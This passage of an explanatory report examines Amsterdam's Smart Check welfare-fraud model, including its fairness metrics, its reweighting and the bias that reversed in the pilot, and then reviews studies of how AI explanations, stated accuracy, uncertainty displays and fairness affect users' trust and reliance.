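| Wrongly flagged, out of those who did not warrant investigation | 43.88% | 25.86% |
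| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 33.33% | 39.60% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by the measures in the first three rows, the third of which is the false positive rate. But a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake, so the model treated Dutch applicants worse by the last measure.

The city chose to equalise the measure in the second row, which Lighthouse Reports calls the false positive share. It saw investigation without cause as a harm and wanted each group to carry the same burden of such investigations. It rejected the measure in the last row as too narrowly focused on the efficiency of the model's predictions. The false positive share is also easier to calculate, because the city could do so by following up only the flagged applications, whereas the false positive rate requires knowing how many of the others were in order.

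But the false positive share depends on how many people in a group could be wrongly flagged in the first place:

$$\text{false positive share} = \text{false positive rate} \times \text{share of the group not warranting investigation}$$

The false positive share is 43.88% × 40.3% for non-Dutch applicants and 25.86% × 53.0% for Dutch applicants. The false positive rate is 70% higher for non-Dutch applicants, but their false positive share is only 29% higher because a smaller proportion of them were recorded as innocent. If the city had lowered their false positive share to the Dutch level of 13.70%, innocent non-Dutch applicants would still have been more likely to face an investigation than innocent Dutch applicants, with a false positive rate of 34% against 26%. If caseworkers had been too quick to label non-Dutch applicants as suspicious, the measure would also have hidden part of the resulting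 unfairness.

The formula also implies that 60% of the non-Dutch and 47% of the Dutch applicants in the table deserved investigation. These cases are therefore unusual, and the first row is a poor guide to how many ordinary applicants the model would flag.

### Correcting the first model

The city first tested the model on applications submitted between April 2021 and March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. On the city's chosen measure, the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

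The city ran the same test on its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do before introducing a model. The caseworkers were biased in the opposite direction and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the team reweighted the training data. Among the cases labelled as worth investigating, it gave Western nationals more weight and non-Western nationals less. Among the other cases, it did the opposite. This weakened the link between nationality and the label, as the lender's weights did for groups A and B. The team did not try to correct other biases.

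After the correction, Western and non-Western nationals had almost the same share of wrong flags in the test data, and internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. However, men were still at a disadvantage. The gap in the share of flags that were mistaken grew substantially, as did the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and people without children.

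Lighthouse Reports treats such side effects as mathematically guaranteed. The impossibility theorems don't prove this, since a better model can shrink several gaps at once. But reweighting the same 3,400 cases gave the model no new information about anyone, so it was unlikely to improve the model in that way.

### The pilot

Lighthouse Reports says the live pilot ran from June to August 2023, while the City of Amsterdam says in its project overview that it started in April. The model scored nearly 1,600 applications, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation.

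The bias returned in the opposite direction. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also sent more people to investigators than the old process had, although the city had built it to send fewer. Its flags were hardly more likely to be right.

The city's overview describes the model's performance differently. It reports that the final evaluation found that the model seemed to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The journalists' account deserves more weight because it uses counts from the pilot, while the overview contains no figures. But those counts also came from the city, and the comparison with caseworkers is weak on either account. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening,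 so nobody could compare the two on the same applications, but the Pulitzer Center article describes a human reviewing each application alongside the model.

In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the city council he had decided to stop the pilot. He later said that it would have been very hard to justify continuing with a biased algorithm, and that other parties would rightly have criticised him for it. The council agreed to end the project the following April.

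### Known and suspected causes

The mismatch between the training data and real applications is well established. It probably explains much of the rise in investigations, because a model trained on data where half the cases are positive will give scores that are too high when few are. Lighthouse Reports concludes that the threshold was too low because the pilot produced more false positives than false negatives, and considers this easy to fix. Raising the threshold would have reduced the number of flags, but nobody tried this in the pilot, so it is unknown whether the remaining flags would have been more accurate than the caseworkers'.

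Nobody has established why the bias reversed. The reweighting may have overcorrected for a population unlike the training cases, or the mix of applicants may have changed. The errors in Amsterdam moved onto Dutch applicants, whose recorded base rate was lower. This does not match the pattern in *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026), which found in simulations that reweighting can shift errors onto smaller groups with higher base rates.

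Chance could also explain the difference. Suppose the pilot had 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men and 98 of the women. Even if the model treated the sexes alike, a difference at least that large, about 22%, would arise by luck about 15% of the time. The same percentage difference would be stronger evidence of bias if there were more wrong flags in total. So the city may have been right to call the bias "inconclusive", but that finding is weak support for a system designed to be demonstrably fair.

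European data protection law prevented the city from giving the journalists individual records, so they sent their tests to officials, who ran them on the real data and returned totals, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*. They received a confusion matrix for each of eight characteristics, on the training, pre-pilot and pilot data, before and after reweighting. Those totals cover one characteristic at a time, so they can't show how the model treated, say, women with a migration background.

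Under this arrangement, the journalists also had to trust the city's calculations. They saw no sign of tampering, but the city couldn't reproduce how it had split the data into training and test cases. Its results for the reweighted model also differed from those in its published bias report by more than rounding would explain, although the conclusions were much the same.

### Whether readability helped

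The readable model let outsiders see how it treated a case. The journalists invented an applicant and traced how the model would score her. But in every published account, people found the biases by counting wrong flags in each group, and the same count would have revealed them in a black-box model.

The curves alone could not have revealed the bias. A curve might show that having more addresses on file raises the score, but not whether foreigners have more addresses, and nationality had no curve because the model didn't use it. The curves also would not show that the labels were doubtful or that half the training cases were positive.

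In an additive model, the gap between two groups' average log-odds is exactly the sum of the gaps in each feature's average contribution, so the city could also have calculated how much of the difference came from addresses, assets or past benefits. This calculation requires each applicant's nationality as well as the model's curves. It might have given the team a specific feature to question before reweighting everything. Neither the city nor Lighthouse Reports describes anyone doing this.

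### The recipients' council and the public record

The Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups, heard about the project in autumn 2021. In March 2022 it advised the city to stop. It considered it discriminatory to use age, objected to the lack of democratic control, and called it disproportionate to process so much personal data when only around 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city removed age and some other variables and continued the project. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the council would ever have approved it, because its members feared another scandal.

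So the recipients changed the model's inputs but had no power over whether the city used it. The elected city council also had little influence at first, because its members learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to begin, after years of development. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that correcting one bias could leave others in place against people who belong to more than one group, such as migrant women. He had objected before the pilot, and in November 2023 he formally recommended ending the project.

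The city was far more open with journalists than most agencies are. It immediately released the model, code and documents they requested. The tests it later ran for them on its own data revealed the bias against parents. A spokesperson confirmed after publication that the city hadn't looked for that bias.

The official public record is less informative. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, last changed in September 2025, lists Smart Check as out of use but does not say that it went wrong. The entry still includes the pre-pilot claims that the model treats groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics and judges applications better than staff do.

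### Stopping or continuing

De Koning and others on the team wanted perhaps another 12 months to test and improve the model, though he conceded that the city could not "definitely" say it wasn't discriminating. De Zwart thought more testing would miss the point because the city had used every tool of responsible AI on a fundamentally bad idea. He thought it could have built a model to find people who were entitled to welfare but hadn't applied. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, asked what else the money could have paid for. The city roughly estimated the project's cost at €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

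Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, pointed out that the cancellation returned applicants to caseworkers whose own bias the city had measured. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council agreed that the old process discriminated, and said her group had always maintained this. Their objection is a strong reason not to treat the cancellation as a solution, but the pilot had still failed to show that the model was better than the caseworkers.

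Amsterdam promised a report on bias in the human process and postponed it several times. In the City of Amsterdam's 2024 draft letter to the city council, *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, Groot Wassink announced a pilot that would add random checks to the investigations prompted by suspicion. The random checks would let the city compare the people its staff suspect with everyone else. They would also show how many ordinary applications contain errors, which Smart Check's designers needed to know when they set the threshold.

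## What explanations do to users' trust and decisions

In Amsterdam's pilot, an employee checked each flag before an investigator took the case. An explanation could help an employee in that role spot a mistaken flag, or it could make the mistake more convincing.

### Measuring trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, so researchers usually measure it by asking people. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026) asked "How much do you trust the algorithm?" after every decision. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) had people rate statements such as "The AI is competent in providing car price estimations" from 1 to 7.

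The questions used to measure trust can determine whether a study finds that explanations increase it. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) used three scales: the system's competence and reliability, how understandable and predictable it was, and trust in general. Three of the four explanation interfaces they tested raised scores for understandability and predictability, but none significantly changed scores on the other two scales. If they had used only the understandability and predictability scale, they could have reported that explanations increase trust.

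Reliance is behaviour, so researchers can observe it. They count how often people agree with the AI or switch to its answer, or measure how far a person's rating is from the system's. Some experiments also give people an alternative to relying on the AI. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people checking a factual claim could use the AI's verdict or choose to do more research. *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025) recorded each decision before and after the explanation appeared, which separates the effect of the explanation from that of the prediction.

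A stricter test is whether people will delegate a decision without seeing the AI's answer. In *The Dynamics of Trust in XAI*, Abbaspour Onari, Baer and colleagues (2026) had 360 people practise telling edible mushrooms from poisonous ones, with charts of Shapley values for a model's predictions. They then judged 20 new mushrooms, any of which they could delegate to the model. Participants earned 15 points for a correct decision and lost 10 or 25 for a wrong one, depending on their group.

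Participants delegated only 35% of the decisions. They were wrong on 45% of those they kept, while the model was wrong on about 20% of those it received. With the 25-point penalty, these error rates imply an average loss of 3 points for each decision kept and an average gain of 7 for each one delegated. Yet most participants said at the end that they tended to trust the model, which shows that a trust questionnaire can be a poor guide to behaviour. The experiment can't show what effect explanations have, because every participant saw them.

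### More acceptance without more accuracy

Suppose people use an AI on 100 yes-or-no cases, and the AI is right in 80. Anyone who rejects its answer must choose the other one. The table shows what people do with and without explanations.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, out of 80 | 60 | 68 |
| Wrong answers accepted, out of 20 | 8 | 16 |
| Total accepted | 68 | 84 |
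| Correct final decisions | 72 | 72 |

Without explanations, people accept 60 right answers and reject 12 wrong ones, making 72 correct decisions. With explanations, they accept 68 right answers and reject 4 wrong ones, which is also 72. Acceptance rises by 16 points but accuracy stays the same, because people accept 8 more right answers and 8 more wrong ones.

At first people accept 75% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. With explanations they accept 85% and 80%, so they have almost stopped telling the two apart. A study that measured only acceptance would miss this change. People would have done better to accept everything, which would have given them 80 correct decisions. Reducing over-reliance (the acceptance of wrong advice) is therefore not the same as improving accuracy, and a study needs to report under-reliance as well. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed,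 13 measured over-reliance but only 8 measured under-reliance.

Acceptance can also be a coincidence, because a person may have reached the same answer alone. To deal with this, 20 of the 22 studies had people decide first and then revise their decision after seeing the advice. Researchers can then calculate two rates from the cases in which the person and the AI first disagreed:

$$\text{relative AI reliance} = \frac{\text{wrong first answers corrected after right advice}}{\text{all wrong first answers that met right advice}}$$

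$$\text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{\text{right first answers kept after wrong advice}}{\text{all right first answers that met wrong advice}}$$

Suppose the people in the example got 67 cases right on their own, 52 where the AI was also right and 15 where it was wrong. In another 28 cases, only the AI was right. Without explanations, people correct 8 of their 28 wrong answers (29%) and keep 12 of the 15 right answers that the AI got wrong (80%). With explanations, they correct 16 of the 28 (57%) but keep only 4 of the 15 (27%). The explanations make people better at correcting their own mistakes but worse at rejecting the AI's.

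### Two meta-analyses

Atf and Lewis combined 90 studies of explainability and trust, chosen from 1,305 they found in three databases. They report a correlation of about 0.2, which means differences in explainability account for roughly 4% of the variation in trust. Their estimate is 0.204 if every study estimates the same true correlation and 0.196 if the true correlation can vary, but they give 0.194 later in the paper. They call the relationship "moderate" in the abstract and weak in the text, and weak is correct on their own scale.

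The correlation also varies widely around the average. The heterogeneity statistic, I², is 78%, so most of the variation in results reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance. The paper's estimate of that variation implies that the true correlation could be anywhere from about zero to almost 0.4, depending on the setting. In one study that Atf and Lewis describe, residents of a Vienna district used a tool that calculated their carbon footprint. Detailed explanations of the calculation hardly affected their trust, which came mostly from the belief that researchers, not a company, had built the tool.

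Atf and Lewis conclude that explainability "does indeed bolster trust", but a correlation can't establish this. Someone who already likes a system may rate both its explanations and its trustworthiness highly. Most of the studies (60 of the 90) measured trust with surveys and questionnaires, so the correlation is also weak evidence of what people did.

Haag's meta-analysis covers 33 experiments that measured how accurately people sorted cases into categories. People who had an AI with explanations outperformed people with no support by 0.52 standard deviations, but that difference includes the effect of the AI's advice. They outperformed people who had the same kind of AI without explanations by only 0.09. In the loan experiment by He and colleagues, one standard deviation was about 11 percentage points of accuracy, so an effect of 0.09 would amount to about one point.

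Even this estimate may be too high, because the weaker studies reported the larger benefits:

| Risk of bias | Advantage of explanations over AI alone, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Low | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Some concerns | 0.11 |
| High | 0.28 |
| All studies | 0.09 |

A typical fault was not describing how participants were assigned to groups. Haag was fairly lenient, and still rated a study as low-risk if its only fault was not publishing a plan in advance. He also compared feature attributions, counterfactuals and examples, and found no significant difference between them.

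In the 100 cases above, explanations changed 16 decisions but didn't change accuracy. A meta-analysis of accuracy can't distinguish this from a case where everyone ignored the explanations, so the non-significant 0.05 doesn't prove that explanations have no effect on decisions.

### When explanations make wrong answers more acceptable

The loan experiment by He and colleagues resembles the worked example. They asked 306 people to judge whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. One group saw only the advice. The others could also explore five kinds of explanation, including Shapley values and counterfactuals, on a dashboard or through one of three chatbots. The figures are averages over participants.

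| Explanations | Agreed with the AI | Final accuracy | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 62% | 35% | 57% |
| Dashboard | 86% | 65% | 50% | 29% |
| Chatbot with menus | 89% | 67% | 60% | 23% |
| Chatbot that questioned the user's reasons | 85% | 64% | 52% | 26% |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 89% | 63% | 48% | 11% |

All four interfaces made people agree with the AI more often and give up more of their own correct answers. Accuracy did not differ significantly. The menu chatbot did best because its users also corrected significantly more of their own mistakes than the group without explanations did. But every group made more errors in the lending decisions than the AI did alone.

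Hunsicker and colleagues designed their explanations to expose the AI's mistakes. Their 218 participants rated six job applicants using each applicant's CV and an AI's suitability score. Three of the scores were accurate and three were 40% too low. Half of the participants also saw a bar chart showing what had raised or lowered each score. For the wrong scores, the bars contradicted the CV. In one chart, for example, an applicant's English lowered her score, although her CV described her as fluent.

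People did notice that something was off, moving an average of 27 points away from the wrong scores and 15 points from the accurate ones. But those who saw the charts stayed closer to the wrong scores than those who didn't. The charts made little difference when the scores were accurate. Stated trust did not change, so a questionnaire would have missed the effect. The researchers had predicted the opposite and found this result in an exploratory analysis, so it needs repeating.

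### Explanations written by language models

In the loan experiment, a GPT-4 chatbot ran the explanation methods and described the results in fluent conversation. Users could ask it anything. Of all the groups, this one was the least likely to resist wrong advice. It was also the worst at naming the features that mattered most to the model, although its members spent an average of 62 minutes on the experiment, compared with 22 minutes for people without explanations. These results are more tentative because He and colleagues added the group after registering their plans for the rest of the study. They suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people think they understand a system better than they do.

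Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, tested the effect of showing people the reasoning that a language model writes before it answers. The 752 participants played hiring managers and earned 7.5 cents for each correct decision. After learning from ten past decisions, they judged each candidate on their own and then saw a recommendation from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Before the recommendation, one group saw only the message "AI is thinking", the second saw a short version of the model's reasoning, and the third saw a longer version.

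For the first 20 candidates, the participants and the model had the same two facts, education and experience. For the next 20, the participants also had a rating of personality fit, which mattered more than education or experience. The model did not have this rating, and the researchers told the participants so. An ideal user would overrule the model more often for these candidates.

| | No reasoning | Short reasoning | Long reasoning |
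|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model, same facts | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreed with the model, extra fact | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from the extra fact, in points | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

All three groups overruled the model more often once they had the extra fact, but those who saw its reasoning did so less. Chen and colleagues call the extra agreement "trust", though they measured reliance. They conclude that seeing the reasoning makes people use their own knowledge less. The agreement figures support this, but the accuracy figures are harder to interpret because the groups that saw reasoning were already slightly more accurate in the first half, which explains part of their smaller gain.

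The length of the reasoning made almost no difference, so a shorter display would not have solved the problem. Hint experiments have shown that such reasoning may also leave out what drove the answer, so a reader could be persuaded by reasons that had little influence on that answer.

GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are now old models. People who accept everything a more accurate model outputs will be right more often, but that doesn't make the remaining mistakes easier to notice.

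### When explanations help

*Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which one kind of explanation improved decisions. The researchers asked 236 people to estimate house prices with an AI's help. Some participants saw only the AI's prediction, and others also saw feature scores or one of two kinds of counterfactual. A point counterfactual describes one altered version of the house that would get a different prediction, such as one with a floor area of 120 square metres. An interval counterfactual gives a range, such as 110 to 130 square metres, which gives more information about the model.

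People with interval counterfactuals made significantly better estimates than people without explanations. The other two groups' estimates were also better, but not significantly. Later, participants could delegate a price estimate to the AI or make it themselves. The interval group delegated more often than the group without explanations. This was probably sensible, because people tended to make larger errors when they relied on themselves.

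Röber and colleagues overstate their results when they describe interval explanations as clearly superior. The interval group used the AI's advice better than the group without explanations, but the estimates showed no significant difference between the kinds of explanation. None of the explanations helped people predict the AI's output for new houses.

Attempts to improve reliance have had mixed results. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, the methods tested improved appropriate reliance in seven studies, made it worse in five, and had no clear effect in six. Explanations based on features or on similar examples generally made no difference. The methods that helped included asking for a second opinion and "cognitive forcing", which makes people think about a case before they can accept the AI's answer.

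### Why people accept wrong answers with explanations

One proposed reason is that people take an explanation as a sign of a good system, regardless of its content. Matschak and colleagues tested a version of this with 200 people, who judged whether 12 cars were worth more than 15,000 dollars. The researchers altered the inputs so that the AI was wrong half the time. Participants who found the AI more transparent also rated it as more competent and held it more responsible for the result. Those who held either belief more strongly switched more often from a right answer to a wrong one. But among participants with similar beliefs about the AI's competence and responsibility, those who found it more transparent made fewer such switches. Perceived transparency therefore seemed to encourage these switches through the two beliefs and otherwise discourage them.

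This evidence is limited because the researchers measured these beliefs but did not control them. Being unsure about car prices, for example, may lead a person both to admire the AI and to follow it. The researchers did control who saw explanations, but seeing them had a correlation of only 0.105 with switching to wrong answers, which could easily be chance in a sample of 200. Another difficulty is that explanations in the job-applicant experiment made people feel they understood the system better but did not raise its ratings for competence. If people there took the charts as a good sign, they probably saw them as a sign of openness.

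A second proposed reason is that checking an AI's answer takes effort. Raees and Papangelis describe evidence that people do it when a mistake would have serious consequences. For example, they check more carefully before sending an email to their boss than when judging the mood of a tweet. An explanation may seem to make checking unnecessary. The success of cognitive forcing fits this account. But in the loan and hiring experiments, everyone had to make a decision before seeing the advice, and explanations still increased agreement with it. The people who spent longest on the loan task also resisted wrong advice least, so evidently people can spend time reading an explanation without checking the answer.

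The third reason is that many explanations give people no way to check the model's answer. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argued in 2023 that explanations improve decisions only when they help the user verify the answer. For example, anyone can follow a line drawn through a maze and see whether it hits a wall. But a loan officer who sees a Shapley value of +20 for income learns how the model used the applicant's income, not whether the applicant will repay.

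This seems the best account of why feature attributions so rarely help. It also fits another result from the house-price experiment. When the researchers hid three of the ten facts about a house, which made the AI's answer harder to judge, people with interval explanations no longer delegated more than the others. But the job-applicant experiment shows that being able to check is not enough. The CV was on the same page as the misleading chart, so a careful reader could have caught the contradiction, but people also need a reason to look. None of these experiments tested the three accounts against each other, and all three could be partly right.

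### Professionals and field trials

Most of this evidence comes from people with little at stake. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were lay people or online crowd workers, and about a third of the studies simulated the AI. Professionals could behave differently in either direction. They know more about the cases, but they have less time and may have used the system for years.

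Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 American hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. Without help, the clinicians' diagnoses were 73% accurate. A good AI model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with explanations. A deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 with explanations. The explanations were heatmaps on chest X-rays, and some of the biased model's heatmaps highlighted areas irrelevant to the diagnosis. The clinicians still followed much of the bad advice, and the heatmaps' 2-point improvement was not statistically significant.

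Heatmaps worked better in a study by Senoner and colleagues (2024), who tested them on factory workers looking for defects in electronic products and on radiologists looking for lung lesions. The factory workers performed 7.7 percentage points better with heatmaps than with the same AI without them, and the radiologists performed 4.7 points better. These gains are much larger than the average in Haag's meta-analysis. They also fit the idea about checking, because an inspector can look at the highlighted spot and see whether there is a scratch.

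Both studies tested professionals, but not on live decisions, so no patient's treatment depended on the answers. Field trials in which professionals do their normal work and only some see explanations appear to be rare. The nearest examples lack part of this comparison. In semiconductor manufacturing, for example, some of the same researchers used Shapley values to help engineers choose changes to a production process. The changes reduced lost output by about a fifth, but no comparison group of engineers used the same model without explanations.

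In child protection, Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills ran a randomised trial in a Colorado county, in which only some cases came with an algorithm's risk score. Access to the score reduced harm to children, but the trial didn't test an explanation of the score. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a software fault gave call screeners some wrong risk scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found that the screeners were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones, although they didn't know about the fault. The screeners had no explanation of the scores, but they could check them against the caller's account and the family's records.

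## What stated accuracy, uncertainty and fairness do to trust

A loan officer can judge a model without an explanation of how it works. Her bank can tell her how often the model was right in tests, how certain its prediction is for each applicant, or how equally it treats two groups. She can also see how well it performs on her own cases.

### Stated and observed accuracy

In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) separated the effect of a model's stated accuracy from that of the accuracy people observe. They asked 1,994 US crowd workers to predict whether real speed-dating participants would want to see their dates again. The workers answered, saw a model's prediction, and could then change their answer. The researchers told some workers nothing about the model's accuracy and told others that it had been right in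 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of earlier cases. Everyone saw the same 40 cases and the same predictions, so only the stated accuracy of the model differed. After 20 cases, a screen showed the workers their own accuracy and the model's, which was always 80%.

A higher stated accuracy made people adopt the model's answer more often and report more trust in it. The effect was smaller but persisted after they had seen the 80% result. A bonus of ten cents per correct answer made no significant difference. In follow-up experiments, the stated accuracy still mattered when the model had just got everything right, but hardly at all when it had been right only 55% of the time. People also trusted a model more if it had performed better in front of them, whatever its stated accuracy.

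Much of this is sensible, because 20 cases are a small sample. A model that is right 90% of the time will get 16 or fewer out of 20 right about 13% of the time, so an observed accuracy of 80% is weak evidence against a claim of 90%. It will get 11 or fewer right less than 0.01% of the time, so an observed accuracy of 55% is very strong evidence against the claim. People also seemed to compare the model with themselves. Their trust tended to rise if the model had scored higher than they had, unless it had fallen far short of its stated accuracy.

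In an experiment on detecting deception in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), stating any accuracy raised people's trust in the machine's answers, even 50%, which is no better than a coin flip when there are two possible answers. The effect almost vanished when the 50% was also explained as a frequency, meaning how many cases the machine gets right out of a given number. Perhaps people take any percentage as a sign that someone has tested the machine and found it good enough to use.

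Accuracy also seems to matter more to users than the faithfulness of explanations. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) compared classifiers that were right 3%, 76% or 97% of the time, with explanations of varying faithfulness. Users never trusted a less accurate classifier more than a more accurate one, whatever explanations each gave. For the 97% classifier, average self-reported trust was 2.7 with both faithful and unfaithful explanations. A lender with an accurate model could therefore give its staff false explanations without losing their trust.

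### Trust after visible errors

Users usually see a model's errors one at a time, and a single error can greatly reduce their trust. Yin and colleagues cite experiments by Dzindolet and colleagues and by Dietvorst and colleagues in which people stopped trusting an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even though it outperformed human predictions. Researchers call this algorithm aversion. Yu and colleagues had people use an automated quality checker in a simulated factory. Participants' trust settled at a level that reflected the checker's accuracy, but failures affected it more than successes did.

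*When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) cites a finding that errors reduce trust by more than an equal number of correct decisions can restore, though a larger number might restore it fully. Suppose each error lowers a user's trust by three points and each correct answer raises it by one. Over 100 cases, trust rises by 20 points if the model is right 80 times but falls by 20 if it is right 70 times, even if the user alone would have been right only 60 times. An asymmetry like this does the most harm when a model is useful but makes fairly frequent mistakes.

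Errors can lower trust only if people notice them. In the hiring experiment by Hunsicker and colleagues, where half of the AI's suitability scores were far too low, trust was 0.44 points lower on a five-point scale for the wrong scores. Participants' surprise at those scores statistically accounted for nearly all of the difference. Yet when they rated the AI's accuracy after each set of three applicants, they gave it 2.72 out of 5 for the accurate set and 2.51 for the inaccurate one. In *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (2023), non-experts often accepted incorrect labels in a dataset as valid, and so overestimated the system's accuracy. A bank therefore can't assume that its loan officers will trust its model less when the model gets worse.

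People can be more tolerant of an algorithm's errors when they have some control over its output. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its predictions slightly. But in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020), people who corrected an image-detection system trusted it significantly less than people who gave no corrections. Later changes in the system's accuracy had no significant effect on their trust. Correcting mistakes probably draws attention to them, so the lower trust may have been better justified.

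### Showing uncertainty

A confidence score for each prediction might help a loan officer decide which predictions to doubt, which the model's overall accuracy can't do. Rechkemmer and Yin repeated the speed-dating task with such scores, varying the model's confidence as well as its stated and observed accuracy. Higher confidence made people believe the predictions were more likely to be correct, but had no reliable effect on how much they said they trusted the model or how often they followed it. Stated and observed accuracy both affected all three.

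Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) looked at whether people use a model's confidence scores to decide when to follow it. People followed the model more when its confidence was higher, but their decisions didn't become more accurate. One reason is that people may be no better than the model on the cases where its confidence is low. If the model is right on 60% of those cases and a loan officer is right on 55%, the results get worse when the officer takes over.

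Conformal prediction sets, which list the outcomes a model can't rule out, have had better results. In a randomised trial, Cresswell and colleagues (2024) found that people given conformal sets were more accurate than people given fixed-size sets with the same coverage. However, *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* reports human experiments in which the sets helped people more with some groups' cases than with others', and equalising coverage between groups widened the gap. Lenders have less to gain than these results suggest because they predict only two outcomes, so a set containing both "repay" and "default" shows a loan officer only that the prediction is uncertain.

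Expressing uncertainty in words can also help. Kim and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with a fictional AI search engine. When its answers included phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less and gave more correct answers, apparently because they accepted fewer of its mistakes. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

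The largest experiment in this area, Li and Aral's *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), measured only acceptance. It showed 4,927 US adults answers from Google's AI search to nine questions, such as whether more gun control leads to less crime. The participants rated the answers on a seven-point trust scale. Each answer appeared in different versions that changed the presentation but kept the same text. The table compares each version with a plain AI answer.

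| Change to the presentation | Effect on trust |
|---|---|
| Ordinary search format, with a statement that generative AI had not written the answer | +0.04 |
| References added | +0.09 |
| Introduction to how AI search works | −0.01 (not significant) |
| Share of users who found it helpful | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Uncertainty highlighting | −0.16 |

The highlighting marked claims in orange if the researchers had found conflicting evidence online, and one version also marked well-supported claims in green. Li and Aral conclude that highlighting reduces trust whether the AI's confidence is high or low, but nobody saw green highlighting alone. Trust was also 0.34 points lower with orange alone than with both colours. If people saw the two versions equally often, the orange-only version lowered trust by about 0.33 points and the two-colour version hardly changed it. Lower trust may well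 be the right response to a claim with evidence against it. The participants had no decision to make, so the experiment can't show whether highlighting improves decisions.

References are a clearer problem because they raised trust about as much when some links were broken, irrelevant or invented as when all were valid. The effects in the table are small for a seven-point scale, but they would still give a company that wants more trust a reason to add links and leave out the warnings.

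### Does a fairer model win more trust?

People who use a model see more of its decisions than the people subject to them. A loan officer sees hundreds of applicants and might notice that the model refuses many good borrowers from one group. An applicant sees only her own decision, so she can't tell whether error rates differ between groups. A fairness constraint can affect her trust only through that decision or through what somebody tells her.

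A simulated hiring task provides evidence that measured fairness raises users' trust. Rasel, Amlan and colleagues (2025) describe it in the literature review of *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness*. The experiment varied how fair the model was when it shortlisted candidates. Participants tended to see the fairer versions as fairer, and this went with greater trust. Changes at the fairer end of the range made the most difference.

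People don't always consider equal treatment by a formal measure fairest, though. Tong and colleagues asked 85 people, most of them with some technical training, to judge cancer-detection systems for two races. In one question, a model trained only on race A was 88% accurate and one trained only on race B was 78% accurate. Participants rated three possible joint systems: one with 88% accuracy for both races, one with 83% for both, and one with 88% for race A and 78% for race B.

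Participants preferred equal accuracy when the separate models had performed equally well, or when they had no information about those models. When the separate models differed by ten points, participants tended to rate the system that kept the difference as fairest. This is odd, because the system with equal accuracy would help race B without making race A worse off. Perhaps they doubted that a system could reach 88% for race B, or took the original figures as the natural starting point. They were less sure when race A had both the higher accuracy and far more training data, since the gap might then come from data collection. No participant was rating a system used in their own care.

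How fair people think a decision about themselves is depends heavily on the result. Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020) asked crowd workers about a fictional algorithm that awarded a qualification on the site where they worked. The workers rated the algorithm as fairer when it decided in their favour, and this affected their ratings more than being told that it was very biased against particular groups. Rasel and colleagues describe another study that compared five styles of explanation, including one based on the findings of an audit. The explanations generally improved understanding, but a favourable outcome raised perceived fairness more than the choice of style did.

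A survey of applicants is therefore a poor test of a lender's fairness. The imaginary lender approves 732 of its 1,000 applicants, including 84 who will default, and most of those approved would probably call the model fair. The 72 good borrowers it refuses have the best reason to complain, but they would be a small minority of respondents.

Lindermayr, Cerrato and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness* that a system can meet a formal fairness criterion and still seem unjust. The usual criteria concern how outcomes are distributed between groups, but people also care whether the process was consistent and impartial, and whether they were given reasons and treated with respect. This argument is plausible. The researchers also claim that people will not trust a system they perceive as unjust, but their framework is at an early stage and they have not yet tested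 the links it proposes.

### Bias explanations in parole decisions

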